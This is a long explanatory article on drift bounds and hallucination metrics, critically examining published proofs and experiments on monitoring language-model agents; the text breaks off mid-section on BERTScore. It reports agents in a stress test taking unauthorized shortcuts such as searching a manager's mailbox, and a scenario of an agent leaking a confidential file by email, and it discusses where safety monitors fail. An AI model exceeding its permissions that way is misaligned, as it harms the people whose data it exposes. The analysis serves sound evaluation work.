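# Drift bounds and hallucination metrics: what they measure and what they can guarantee

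## What do "drift", "reference" and "guarantee" mean for a model that writes text?

A drift bound is a mathematical statement that the output or behaviour of an AI system stays within a stated distance of some reference. A hallucination metric is a score for how often a system presents something false or unsupported as fact. Both come from work on generative AI, the programs that produce text, pictures or speech on request, and both express a worry about the output as a number. Some proposals treat a low enough number as a guarantee of safety. Most of the mathematics behind these proposals is not difficult, and the problems usually lie in what the number measures and which reference it is measured from.

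The reference is the text, probability distribution or model that somebody has chosen to treat as correct. Drift is the measured distance between that reference and what the system does now. A threshold is the value of drift above which an operator blocks, flags or corrects an output. Published papers use "drift" more loosely. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measure it at each turn of a conversation as the gap between the model under test and a stronger model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses the word for the variation in outputs when the same prompt is run many times, and has a separate term for change over time. In *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025), drift is the step-to-step rate of change in an entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is.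 Readers need to know which definition is being used before they can judge a claim of "low drift".

### A distribution over texts

A language model is a function. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

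P(text | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(last token | everything before it)

If a model assigns "New" a probability of 0.5 and then "York" a probability of 0.8, "New York" has a probability of 0.4. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, put a typical vocabulary at around 10,000 tokens and a few paragraphs of English at around 100 tokens. There are therefore about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of that length, and the model assigns almost all of them some probability, usually a tiny one. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, observe that having so many possible replies generally makes it impossible to calculate the exact chance of a harmful one by going through them all.

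Baptista and colleagues describe the target of basic training as the distribution of all existing text, which developers approximate with a very large sample. A high probability then means that people would be likely to write the text next, not that the text is true. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that later stages of training and the rule for choosing tokens complicate even that interpretation.

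Because the program draws tokens at random, one prompt yields many outputs. An operator can set the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the program always picks the most probable token, but in practice the output can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open model and getting 80 different texts. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The texts differed because servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding errors. When the company fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts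 were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips matter too. Anyone giving a guarantee about "the model's answer" therefore has to specify whether it concerns one text or the whole distribution, and on what set-up.

### What the distance lies between

The simplest kind of distance is between two texts. A program can count the words that differ, or convert each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists. The Feynman outputs differ in wording at the 103rd token, but both versions are true because Queens is part of New York City.

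A distance between two probability distributions compares all the texts a model might write with all the texts a reference might write, weighting each text by its probability. Two models can be close in this sense and still produce different texts on a given run. Measuring the distance requires either the probabilities or a great many samples.

Finally, drift can be measured as a distance between internal states, the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. *HoloAegis* (2026), a proposed safety filter for language models, converts a conversation into such lists and keeps two running averages, one that adapts quickly and one that adapts slowly. Its drift score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages, and it raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The reference is the conversation's own recent past, so a conversation that goes wrong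 in its first line and continues the same way would score close to zero. Closeness inside a network also does not reliably mean closeness in meaning. Baptista and colleagues point out that nothing in current training ensures that two synonyms get similar lists of numbers.

### Three divergences, worked through

Most of the formal work is about distributions, and three measures come up repeatedly. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and only three answers are possible. R is the reference and M is the model under test.

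| Answer | R | M | M ÷ R | log₂(M ÷ R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Sydney | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 2 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |

The Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence of M from R is the average of the last column, weighted by how often M gives each answer:

KL(M‖R) = Σ M(x) · log₂[M(x) ÷ R(x)] = 0.4 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 bits

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, so swapping M and R changes the result, here to KL(R‖M) = 0.5 bits. It also has no upper limit. If R gave Sydney a probability of zero, KL(M‖R) would be infinite, however rarely M gave that answer.

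The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both awkward features by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, A = (M + R) ÷ 2, which here is 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15:

JS(M, R) = ½ KL(M‖A) + ½ KL(R‖A) ≈ ½ × 0.120 + ½ × 0.141 ≈ 0.13 bits

Swapping M and R does not change the value. The value also cannot exceed 1, as *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) proves. A(x) is at least half of M(x), so the ratio M(x) ÷ A(x) is at most 2 and its base-2 logarithm is at most 1. The same holds for R. The bound applies even when the two distributions have no outcome in common, and *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) describes this as part of the measure's appeal in applications.

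Max-divergence ignores averages and takes the largest entry in the last column:

D∞(M‖R) = log₂ maxₓ[M(x) ÷ R(x)] = log₂ 4 = 2 bits

A max-divergence of 2 bits means that M makes no answer more than four times as likely as R does. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, treat KL and max-divergence as members of one family and prove that KL never exceeds max-divergence, so a cap on max-divergence also caps KL. A small KL divergence, however, does not guarantee a small max-divergence. An output with probability one in a million under R and one in a thousand under M adds only about 0.01 bits to the KL divergence but raises the max-divergence to about 10 bits.

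The drift of a whole text also depends on its length. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and KL divergence adds up from token to token. An average of 0.01 bits per token comes to 10 bits over a text of 1,000 tokens, so a drift figure per token is very different from one per text.

None of the three formulas contains any information about Australia. If we swapped the names Canberra and Sydney throughout the table, the reference would strongly favour the wrong city, but every value would stay the same.

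### Four kinds of guarantee

"Guarantee", like "drift", has several meanings. In the strictest sense, a guarantee covers every output, as in "This cash machine cannot pay out more than 300 euros at a time." A single counterexample refutes such a statement. Testing can prove it only if the tests cover every case, and they will not cover all 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts.

A weaker guarantee includes a probability, such as "A ticket in this lottery has one chance in ten million of winning the jackpot." The figure follows from how the draw works, so nobody needs to watch a draw to know it. Regulators sometimes accept either kind of guarantee. The American helicopter rule in eCFR's *§ 29.337 Limit maneuvering load factor* lets a designer build for a fixed range of loads, or for a narrower range if the designer demonstrates that pilots are extremely unlikely to exceed it. For language models, Nazeri and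 colleagues find particular harmful replies to a prompt and add up their exact probabilities. This proves that the chance of a harmful reply is at least that sum, but it doesn't set an upper limit.

Often the probability is unknown and has to be estimated from a sample. The result is a statement of statistical confidence: "None of the 1,000 bulbs we tested failed, so we are 99 per cent confident that fewer than 0.53 per cent of the bulbs from this production line are faulty." The figure comes from the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to put limits on an unknown rate. With no failures in n independent trials, the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of error, here 0.01. The 99 per cent means that the method's limits contain the true rate at least 99 times in 100. The limit applies only to the process that produced the sample. For example, when Nazeri and colleagues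 sampled one model's replies to one prompt, they saw no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

The remaining kind of guarantee depends on a model of the system being right, as in "If the steel is as strong as the supplier claims, the bridge will carry 40 tonnes." If the steel is weaker than that, the bridge may fall even though the proof has no errors. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems meet a specification (a precise statement of the property wanted), typically start from such a model. The drift bound of Dongre and colleagues is also conditional, because it assumes an equation for how drift changes from one turn to the next.

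These kinds of guarantee can be combined, since a guarantee about a probability or about every output can also be conditional. Any guarantee of harmlessness also needs an oracle, meaning the rule, classifier or person whose verdict counts as correct. Nazeri and colleagues allow the oracle to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. With the list, "harmless" means only that the text contains no banned word, so the proof doesn't rule out other kinds of harm.

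### Where a deviation bound works

Engineers have long used bounds on deviation with good results. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. An aircraft's flight envelope is a set of limits on speed, angle and load beyond which the crew may lose control or the structure may fail. Airbus (2023) explains that computers on its modern airliners keep the pitch, bank, speed, angle of attack and load factor (lift as a multiple of weight) within those limits. The company reports a fall of 89 per cent in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of aircraft with this protection. Those aircraft also differ from their predecessors in other ways, so the protection may not account for the whole fall.

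The bound works here for three reasons. Instruments measure the aircraft's state. The acceptable range is known in advance; for instance, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires engineers to design airliners for a positive load factor of at least 2.5. The dynamics are also known, so the computer can calculate how moving a control surface now will change the load a moment later.

The protection is lost if any one of these conditions is missing. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the unreliable data, disengaged the autopilot and reverted to a mode with fewer protections. The aircraft crashed. The safe range of speeds was still well defined, but the system no longer had a reliable measurement to compare with it.

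Each of the three conditions may not hold for open-ended text, and anyone defining a drift bound for a language model has to answer three questions that aircraft designers have largely settled.

Dongre and colleagues use GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, as the reference, but they say it is "not treated as ground truth". Others use a source document or an earlier version of the same model. The reference has to come from outside the system, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives a simple argument for this. Suppose a monitor sees only a system's internal records. Two situations can produce identical records even though the system ought to serve a different goal in each, so that one is a case of drift and the other is not. The monitor must return the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one. The paper still allows for statistical guarantees if someone supplies reference labels from outside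 the system.

Load factor bears directly on whether a wing breaks, but the distances used to measure drift in text have no such fixed connection with whether a sentence is false. These distances measure differences in wording or probability, or the angle between two lists of numbers, and anyone who relies on them has to show that the connection exists.

Staying close to a reference does not by itself make a model's output safe. Engineers set an aircraft's operating limits by establishing that it survives within them, but drift thresholds are often chosen in other ways. The entropy-based proposal of 2025 sets a tunable tolerance of 0.001 nats per step (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and suggests a stricter value where the stakes are high. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a scheme for monitoring AI agents, derives its threshold from the number of false alarms an operator will tolerate, and accepts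 that a novel but correct line of reasoning may set off the alarm. A threshold chosen this way controls how often false alarms interrupt the operator, but someone has to measure separately how many false or harmful outputs fall below it.

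## What do the published drift bounds prove?

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a drift bound, with a full proof, for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by searching a database or sending an email. Bhardwaj takes the idea of a contract from software engineering, where programmers write down conditions that code must satisfy and let the computer check them. A contract for an agent is a list of rules about its replies and actions. Hard rules, such as a ban on revealing personal data, allow no exceptions. An agent may break a soft rule, such as one that requires a professional tone, if it complies again within a set number of steps. When it breaks a soft rule, a monitoring program can identify the rule and request a better reply.

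### The drift score

At each step the monitor calculates a score with two components:

D = w₁ × (weighted share of rules broken) + w₂ × JS(recent actions, reference actions)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the frequencies of the agent's recent actions and their frequencies in a calibration session in which the agent behaved acceptably. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the agent is breaking one of ten equally weighted rules, and the divergence is 0.2. The score is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13. The score cannot exceed 1 because neither component can.

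The share of broken rules rises only after something has gone wrong. Bhardwaj includes the divergence as an early warning, because an agent may start to use its tools in unusual proportions before it breaks a rule. The proportions may also change for harmless reasons, such as when customers ask about something new. Bhardwaj accepts that the reference can then be out of date and cause false alarms.

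### From an assumed equation to a bound

The theorem starts from an assumption about how drift changes over time:

dD = (α − γD)dt + σdW

α is the rate at which the agent would move away from the reference if nothing corrected it. The correction has strength γ and grows in proportion to the drift. The last term adds continuous random noise of size σ. The equation defines an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which physicists have used since 1930 to describe the motion of particles in a fluid.

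The long-run mean, α/γ, comes from the bracket. It is the value of D at which the push α equals the pull γD, so drift stops changing on average. Drift tends to fall above that level, where the pull is stronger, and to rise below it.

To find the variance, let e be the difference between D and α/γ. The equation becomes de = −γe dt + σdW. The pull shrinks the expected value of e² at the rate 2γ, while the noise adds σ² to it per unit of time:

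d/dt E[e²] = −2γE[e²] + σ²

The two effects balance when E[e²] = σ²/2γ, and this is the long-run variance. Since the noise is Gaussian, drift in the long run follows a normal distribution with this mean and variance. A standard inequality for normal distributions then limits the chance that drift is more than η above its mean:

P(D > α/γ + η) ≤ exp(−γη²/σ²)

For example, if α = 0.02, γ = 0.2 and σ = 0.03, the mean is 0.02 ÷ 0.2 = 0.10. The variance is 0.0009 ÷ 0.4 = 0.00225, so the standard deviation is about 0.047. To exceed 0.25, drift must be more than 0.15 above its mean, which has a probability of at most exp(−0.2 × 0.0225 ÷ 0.0009) = exp(−5), or about 0.007. For a normal distribution, the exact probability is about 0.0008.

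Bhardwaj also solves the inequality for γ, so a developer can choose a maximum drift and an acceptable risk and calculate how strong the correction has to be. For a maximum drift of 0.25 and a risk of exp(−5), with α and σ as above, the formula gives γ = 0.2.

The 0.007 applies to a single moment after the process has settled. It does not limit the chance that drift exceeds 0.25 at some point in a session, which is what an operator would usually want to know. An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process eventually crosses every level with probability 1. If one unit of time is one turn of conversation, the process in the example takes about 670 turns on average to first cross 0.25. In a 100-turn session, the chance of at least one crossing is more than one in ten.

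### Applying the theorem to an agent

The theorem is correct for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes, and its main formulas are textbook results, but an agent's drift may not be such a process. Bhardwaj gives each term an interpretation (α, for instance, covers the fading influence of the instructions as a conversation grows) but does not derive the equation from anything about language models. The equation has a constant push and smooth noise, which almost rule out sudden jumps, yet an agent's drift may well jump if it opens a misleading document at turn nine.

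The process can also take values that a drift score cannot. In the example above, it is below zero nearly 2 per cent of the time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a follow-up paper, acknowledges that drift can be negative in the model but calls the probability negligible.

Bhardwaj concludes from the theorem that mean drift stays below 1 if γ is greater than α. This is true but adds nothing, because the score cannot exceed 1 anyway. An agent that broke every rule at every step and never performed an action from the reference session would have a drift of exactly 1. The condition also allows very high drift, such as a mean of 0.95 when α = 0.19 and γ = 0.20. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* still calls this condition "the design criterion". The formula that starts from a chosen maximum is much more useful, but to use it a developer has to know α, σ and how a given correction method changes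 γ.

The theorem also defines D as the Jensen-Shannon divergence alone, while the experiments use D for the composite score, which includes broken rules. A bound on the divergence does not limit the composite. An agent that used its tools in exactly the reference proportions but broke half of its rules would have a divergence of zero and, with equal weights, a composite score of 0.25.

Another result in the paper depends on weaker assumptions. Suppose the agent complies at each step with probability q, and correction repairs a violation with probability r. The chance that the agent recovers from every violation in T steps is then at least 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r). With q = 0.99, r = 0.95 and T = 100, the bound is 0.95. Bhardwaj contrasts this with the chance of no violations, 0.99¹⁰⁰ or about 0.37. The bound holds even if violations tend to cluster, because it only adds up the chances of failure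 at each step. But it is sensitive to r. Correction worked only 17 per cent of the time for one of the models in Bhardwaj's experiments, and with r = 0.17 the bound drops from 0.95 to 0.17. The bound also counts a repaired violation as a success, which is reasonable for a rude reply but not for a leaked file.

### Twelve turns of financial advice

Bhardwaj tested the drift theorem on four models that gave advice on financial subjects such as retirement planning and debt. Each model held 30 conversations of 12 turns under a contract and 30 without one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged every reply against 12 rules. Bhardwaj then fitted the average path of an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process to each model's drift. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in drift that the fitted curve accounts for.

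| Model | Mean drift | Highest drift | Successful corrections | Fitted γ | Fitted long-run drift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.109 | 0.169 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.500 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.180 | 0.253 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.349 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.069 | 0.144 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.198 | 0.264 | 17% | 0.21 | 0.259 | 0.64 |

Drift did stay low, with a maximum of 0.264, and Bhardwaj considers the prediction confirmed. But the timing of the drift fits the theorem less well. An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process that starts below its long-run mean rises fastest at first, on average, and then levels off. GPT-5.2's drift instead stayed at about 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 at turn 12, and the other models also drifted more in the second half. GPT-5.2's drift was highest in the last turn measured, so the data do not show where the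 rise would have stopped.

The fitted curves do not answer that question either. The paper's abstract puts long-run drift below 0.27, but three of the four fitted long-run values are higher. That figure matches the highest drift seen within 12 turns. With a γ of 0.01, drift moves only about 11 per cent of the way to its long-run level in 12 turns, so the fitted level is extrapolated far beyond the data. Two models have a fitted level of exactly 0.500, which looks more like a limit in the fitting program than a measurement.

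In the theory, γ is the strength of the correction. Mistral Large 3 has the highest fitted γ, yet correction worked less often for it than for any other model. A further experiment switched correction off in six-turn conversations. This should have lowered γ and raised mean drift, but each of the four models had the same mean drift, to three decimal places, with and without correction. Mean drift also stayed the same when Bhardwaj removed every rule from the contract. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of the score, because an agent without rules cannot break any, so the first component should fall to zero. Bhardwaj concludes that drift monitoring works independently of the rules. The results also suggest that correction, on which the theorem depends, had no measurable effect on drift.

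The study also lacks a comparison group. Bhardwaj does not report drift scores for the conversations without contracts, explaining that they had no specification to measure drift against. The hypothesis that drift grows without limit when nobody enforces a contract therefore remains untested. A partial test was possible, because the evaluator later counted broken rules in those conversations.

### Did the contracts reveal violations or cause them?

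That count matters for the paper's main experimental finding, which comes from 420 six-turn conversations with seven models. The models complied with the soft rules 82.9 per cent of the time on average under a contract, compared with 98.2 per cent without one. The evaluator found about 6.15 soft violations per conversation with a contract and 0.10 without. Models therefore appeared to break the rules about sixty times as often when the rules were in their instructions.

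Bhardwaj calls this the "transparency effect" and argues that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. The paper compares a contract to a suite of software tests, which exposes bugs without creating them.

This explanation doesn't fit the figure of 0.10, which comes from checking the conversations without contracts for violations. The evaluator replayed those conversations afterwards against the same rules and found between 0.00 and 0.30 soft violations per conversation, depending on the model. If contracts only made existing violations visible, the replay should have found about six per conversation.

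The numbers fit a contract with six soft rules, of which a model breaks about one per turn. That would give a compliance of five-sixths, or 83 per cent, and six violations in six turns. For GPT-5.2 the count hardly varied between conversations within each condition, so the difference between the two conditions was 33.8 standard deviations, where statisticians usually call 0.8 large. Perhaps a single rule failed at almost every turn under a contract and never without one. The contract could cause this because it adds a long list of rules to the prompt and sometimes a second request to the model, and the soft rules include limits on cost. Alternatively, the evaluator may have treated the two sets of conversations differently. The published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but neither explanation involves transparency in Bhardwaj's sense.

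The results for hard rules are more favourable. With a contract, compliance rose from 83.8 to 88.2 per cent for Mistral Large 3 and from 91.4 to 94.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The other five models complied almost perfectly with or without one.

### Stable drift, far from the reference

Dongre and colleagues, who use GPT-4.1 as the reference, published an earlier bound in October 2025. Their drift is the KL divergence of the test model's next-token probabilities from those of GPT-4.1, so low drift means only that a model behaves like GPT-4.1, including where GPT-4.1 is wrong. They describe the change from one turn to the next with this equation:

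Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The function g is the systematic tendency of drift to rise or fall, ηₜ is noise that never exceeds ε in size, and δₜ is the effect of an intervention such as reminding the model of its goal. If D* is the level at which drift stays the same on average, they obtain:

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄) ÷ (1 − λ)

Here δ̄ is the average effect of the interventions and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The formula is easy to justify when there are no interventions. If each turn multiplies the distance from D* by at most λ, and noise then adds at most ε, the distance after many turns is at most ε(1 + λ + λ² + …) = ε ÷ (1 − λ). With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1, drift ends up within 2 of D*. But assuming that λ is less than 1 already assumes that drift does not run away, so the bound is not evidence that it doesn't.

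With interventions, the formula fails as written. If δ̄ is greater than ε, which Dongre and colleagues present as sufficiently strong intervention, the last term is negative. After enough turns, the formula would require the distance |Dₜ − D*| to be negative, which is impossible. A correct version would have to recalculate D* with the interventions included. Dongre and colleagues call their result an "interpretive bound" and do not claim that it describes every model, so most of the evidence for how models drift has to come from the experiments.

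In one experiment, the models rewrote a passage over eight turns. They had to keep to three bullet points, a formal tone and a word limit, while new instructions asked them to be more conversational or to add a personal anecdote. Average drift settled at about 15.0 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 17.5 for one with 8 billion. GPT-4.1, measured against itself, settled at about 0.7. That figure should be zero, so some of the measured drift probably comes from the measuring procedure.

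None of the models showed runaway drift, which counts against the common view that drift must accumulate as a conversation gets longer. But their drift settled at high levels. Even if the unit is bits rather than nats, a KL divergence of 15 means that a typical output of the test model is about 33,000 times as probable under that model as under GPT-4.1, so a bound that holds drift near this level still allows the model to be far from its reference.

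Another experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the test models played the customers. Dongre and colleagues reminded the models of their goal at turns four and seven. Average drift fell by 6 to 12 per cent, and ratings by o1, an OpenAI model acting as judge, rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. The benefit was more visible in the ratings than in the drift. In the rewriting task, the effect was less consistent. With reminders, the smaller Llama model's estimated long-run drift fell from 20.4 to 17.6, but the larger one's rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

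### Is there a restoring force?

The equation assumes that something pulls drift back when it gets too high. To look for this restoring force, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes in drift:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise

The paper reports a negative slope b in every case, which means drift tended to fall after a high value and rise after a low one. It interprets this as a restoring force.

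Rolls of a die would pass the same test. After a six, the next roll is 2.5 lower on average, and after a one it is 2.5 higher, although the rolls are independent. Any series of independent values around a constant should give a slope of about −1, because the present value doesn't affect the next one, so a present value that is one point higher makes the expected change one point lower. R² should be about 0.5, because the present and next values contribute equally to the variation in the changes.

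Two of the three fits without reminders are very close to this. GPT-4.1 had a slope of −0.957 and an R² of 0.494, and the larger Llama model had a slope of −1.049 and the same R². The smaller Llama model had a slope of −1.432 without reminders and −2.444 with them. A slope of b multiplies the deviation from D* by 1 + b at each turn. If −2.444 were accurate, the multiplier would be −1.444 and drift would be unstable, swinging from one side of D* to the other in growing steps. Each line was fitted to only seven changes, from eight turns, so chance could easily produce slopes like these.

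Drift that is only independent noise around a constant can still stay bounded over eight turns, but this gives no reason to expect drift to come back down after a large disturbance. An experiment could test whether it does by raising drift once, for instance with a single misleading instruction, and then letting the conversation continue without correction.

### An error floor of the same form

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, arrive at a similar formula for teams of agents that improve by "reflection". The agents write comments on their own work into a shared memory, which then guides their next attempt. Let V be the gap between the team's performance and the best possible performance, on a scale from 0 to 1. In each round, useful comments close a share γ of the gap and bad comments add up to ν:

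E[Vₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 − γ)Vₜ + ν

In the long run, the expected gap is at most ν/γ. With γ = 0.2 and ν = 0.02, a team that starts with a gap of 0.50 has an expected gap of at most 0.42 after one round, 0.356 after two, and about 0.10 in the long run. Bhardwaj's mean, α/γ, has the same form, as does Dongre and colleagues' estimate of long-run drift, a/(−b). This ratio appears whenever a model combines a constant push with a pull proportional to the distance. The three papers share that assumption, so the recurring ratio is not independent evidence that agents behave this way.

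Chen and colleagues are more careful about what their ratio means. They point out that an upper limit does not show that any error remains. A positive floor also requires assuming that harmful comments keep adding at least a fixed amount of error, and they explain how to check this against recorded runs. Their V measures how well the agents do their task, whereas the other two papers measure distance from a reference and leave open how that distance relates to success.

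They also prove a limit on checkers that have access only to the text of the comments. Two environments can produce the same comments even when a comment that helps in one does harm in the other. A text-only checker accepts the same comments in both, so in at least one of them the expected error ends no lower than it started. *The Ineliminable Anchor* uses a similar argument about monitors with access only to a system's internal records. Text-only checks can still be useful in practice. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the final error was 0.42 when every comment was accepted, 0.28 with a text-only checker, and 0.14 with a checker that had access to the real results of the agents' actions.

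### Safe steps that add up to a leak

A bound on drift at each step can also miss harm that arises from a combination of steps. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential file, summarizes it and emails the summary to somebody outside the company. Reading the file and sending an email may each be part of the job, but together they leak data. Bhardwaj's divergence would have trouble with this case because it compares how often each action occurs and ignores the order. An agent that sends an email before reading the file has the same action frequencies as one that reads the file first, but only the second can leak the file's contents.

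Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that tracks the whole sequence. It records the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. From these it derives one of five risk levels, the highest of which is a violation. The researchers ran an agent 357 times on 40 tasks and estimated how often it moves from one level to another. The monitor uses these frequencies to calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps, and raises an alarm when the chance is too high.

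On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7 per cent of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8 per cent of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6 per cent of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2 per cent of safe runs. When the judge was also given the three most recent actions, those rates rose to 57.9 per cent and 47.1 per cent.

The comparison probably overstates the value of following the sequence, because the monitor also has information about the type of task. Violations occurred in all 100 runs of communication tasks and in 80 of 100 runs of data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of the 157 runs that involved system administration or debugging. A rule that raised an alarm for every communication or data-handling task, without looking at any action, would have done about as well as the monitor. Over all 357 runs, it would have caught 180 of 186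 violations (97 per cent) and raised false alarms on 20 of 171 safe runs (12 per cent).

The definition of a violation is also crude, because the labels record whether the agent sent an email after seeing sensitive data, but not what the email contained. An agent that removed every confidential detail would still count as a violator. The example of the file and the email does not depend on these numbers, since it requires only that two permitted actions can have a forbidden result.

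Dhodapkar and Pishori also calculate that every agent eventually commits a violation if it runs forever without supervision. Like the certainty that an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process crosses every level, this follows from the design of the model. An agent in the model always has some chance of moving to a higher risk level and can never leave the violation state. Real agents stop when they finish their tasks, so the useful figure is the chance of a violation during a task.

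### Low drift from agents that do little

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within their permissions. Each of its 648 tasks has a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that the agent isn't authorized to take. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email has all the contact details it needs, but it could also search a manager's mailbox for background. A run counts as drift if the agent takes at least one action listed as unauthorized. The table shows the results for 4 of the 13 models, as shares of all runs.

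| Model | Finished the task | Drifted | Finished without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.269 | 0.029 | 0.251 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.825 | 0.236 | 0.627 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.923 | 0.571 | 0.399 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.925 | 0.605 | 0.370 |

Llama-4-Maverick drifted least of all 13 models, but it finished only about a quarter of its tasks. Cao and colleagues observe that "a model that fails to act cannot drift". The model would rank first by drift but last by tasks finished without drifting.

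The capable models did not have to drift to succeed. For 86 per cent of the tasks the researchers analysed, at least one model finished at least once without any unauthorized action. The researchers describe the test as a stress test and put a temptation into every task, so the drift rates do not show how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary use.

They also ran four of the models in a framework that makes an agent write a plan before carrying it out. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this cut the drift rate from 0.61 to 0.08. But the share of drift-free runs in which the model finished its task fell from 0.94 to 0.23. Someone who chose the framework for its low drift rate would get an agent that usually stayed within its permissions but seldom finished its task.

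## Can the distance between two texts show that one of them is wrong?

The simplest drift score compares one output with one reference text. Developers use such scores to grade answers automatically, and some filters reject a text that is too far from an approved one. Suppose the reference is "The bridge opened in 1932." The reply "The bridge opened in 1923." is wrong, and the reply "Traffic first crossed it in March 1932." is right. A useful distance would put the correct reply nearer to the reference, but common distances often put the wrong one nearer.

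### Counting shared words

ROUGE is a family of scores that researchers designed for grading summaries. Its simplest member, ROUGE-1, counts the words that two texts share. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. Their harmonic mean, called F1, simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

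The wrong reply shares four words with the reference, so its score is 2 × 4 ÷ (5 + 5) = 0.80. The right reply shares only "in" and "1932", which gives 2 × 2 ÷ (7 + 5) = 0.33. Other replies fare no better:

| Answer | ROUGE-1 F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1923. | 0.80 | No |
| The bridge did not open in 1932. | 0.67 | No |
| In 1932. | 0.57 | Yes |
| Traffic first crossed it in March 1932. | 0.33 | Yes |

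ROUGE-1 also ignores word order, so "Anna paid Ben" gets a perfect score against "Ben paid Anna".

Long answers score badly even when they are right. An answer of n words that contains the whole five-word reference scores 10 ÷ (n + 5). At 29 words, this drops below 0.3, which researchers often use as the pass mark for ROUGE-L, a variant that counts the words in the longest series found in the same order in both texts. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) found that one model's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below this mark, whether or not they were correct.

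### When can a threshold work?

To sort answers without error, a threshold τ needs every acceptable answer to lie nearer to the reference than every unacceptable one:

d(acceptable answer, reference) ≤ τ < d(unacceptable answer, reference)

If the distance d is 1 − F1, the right reply about traffic has a distance of 0.67 and the reply with the wrong year has a distance of 0.20. The threshold would have to be at least 0.67 to accept the first and below 0.20 to reject the second, so no threshold works. If only a few answers break this separation condition, a threshold can still be useful, but somebody has to measure how often that happens.

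Checks based on text distance are likely to fail in some cases because people can reverse a statement by adding "not", changing a digit or swapping a name, while a faithful restatement in new words replaces most of the text. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured word overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. In a set of test sentences, the average overlap was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements.

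### Matching words by meaning

Word overlap gives no credit for synonyms. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and two older scores rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore replaces exact matching with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token from the token and its context. A program compares two embeddings u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

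cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

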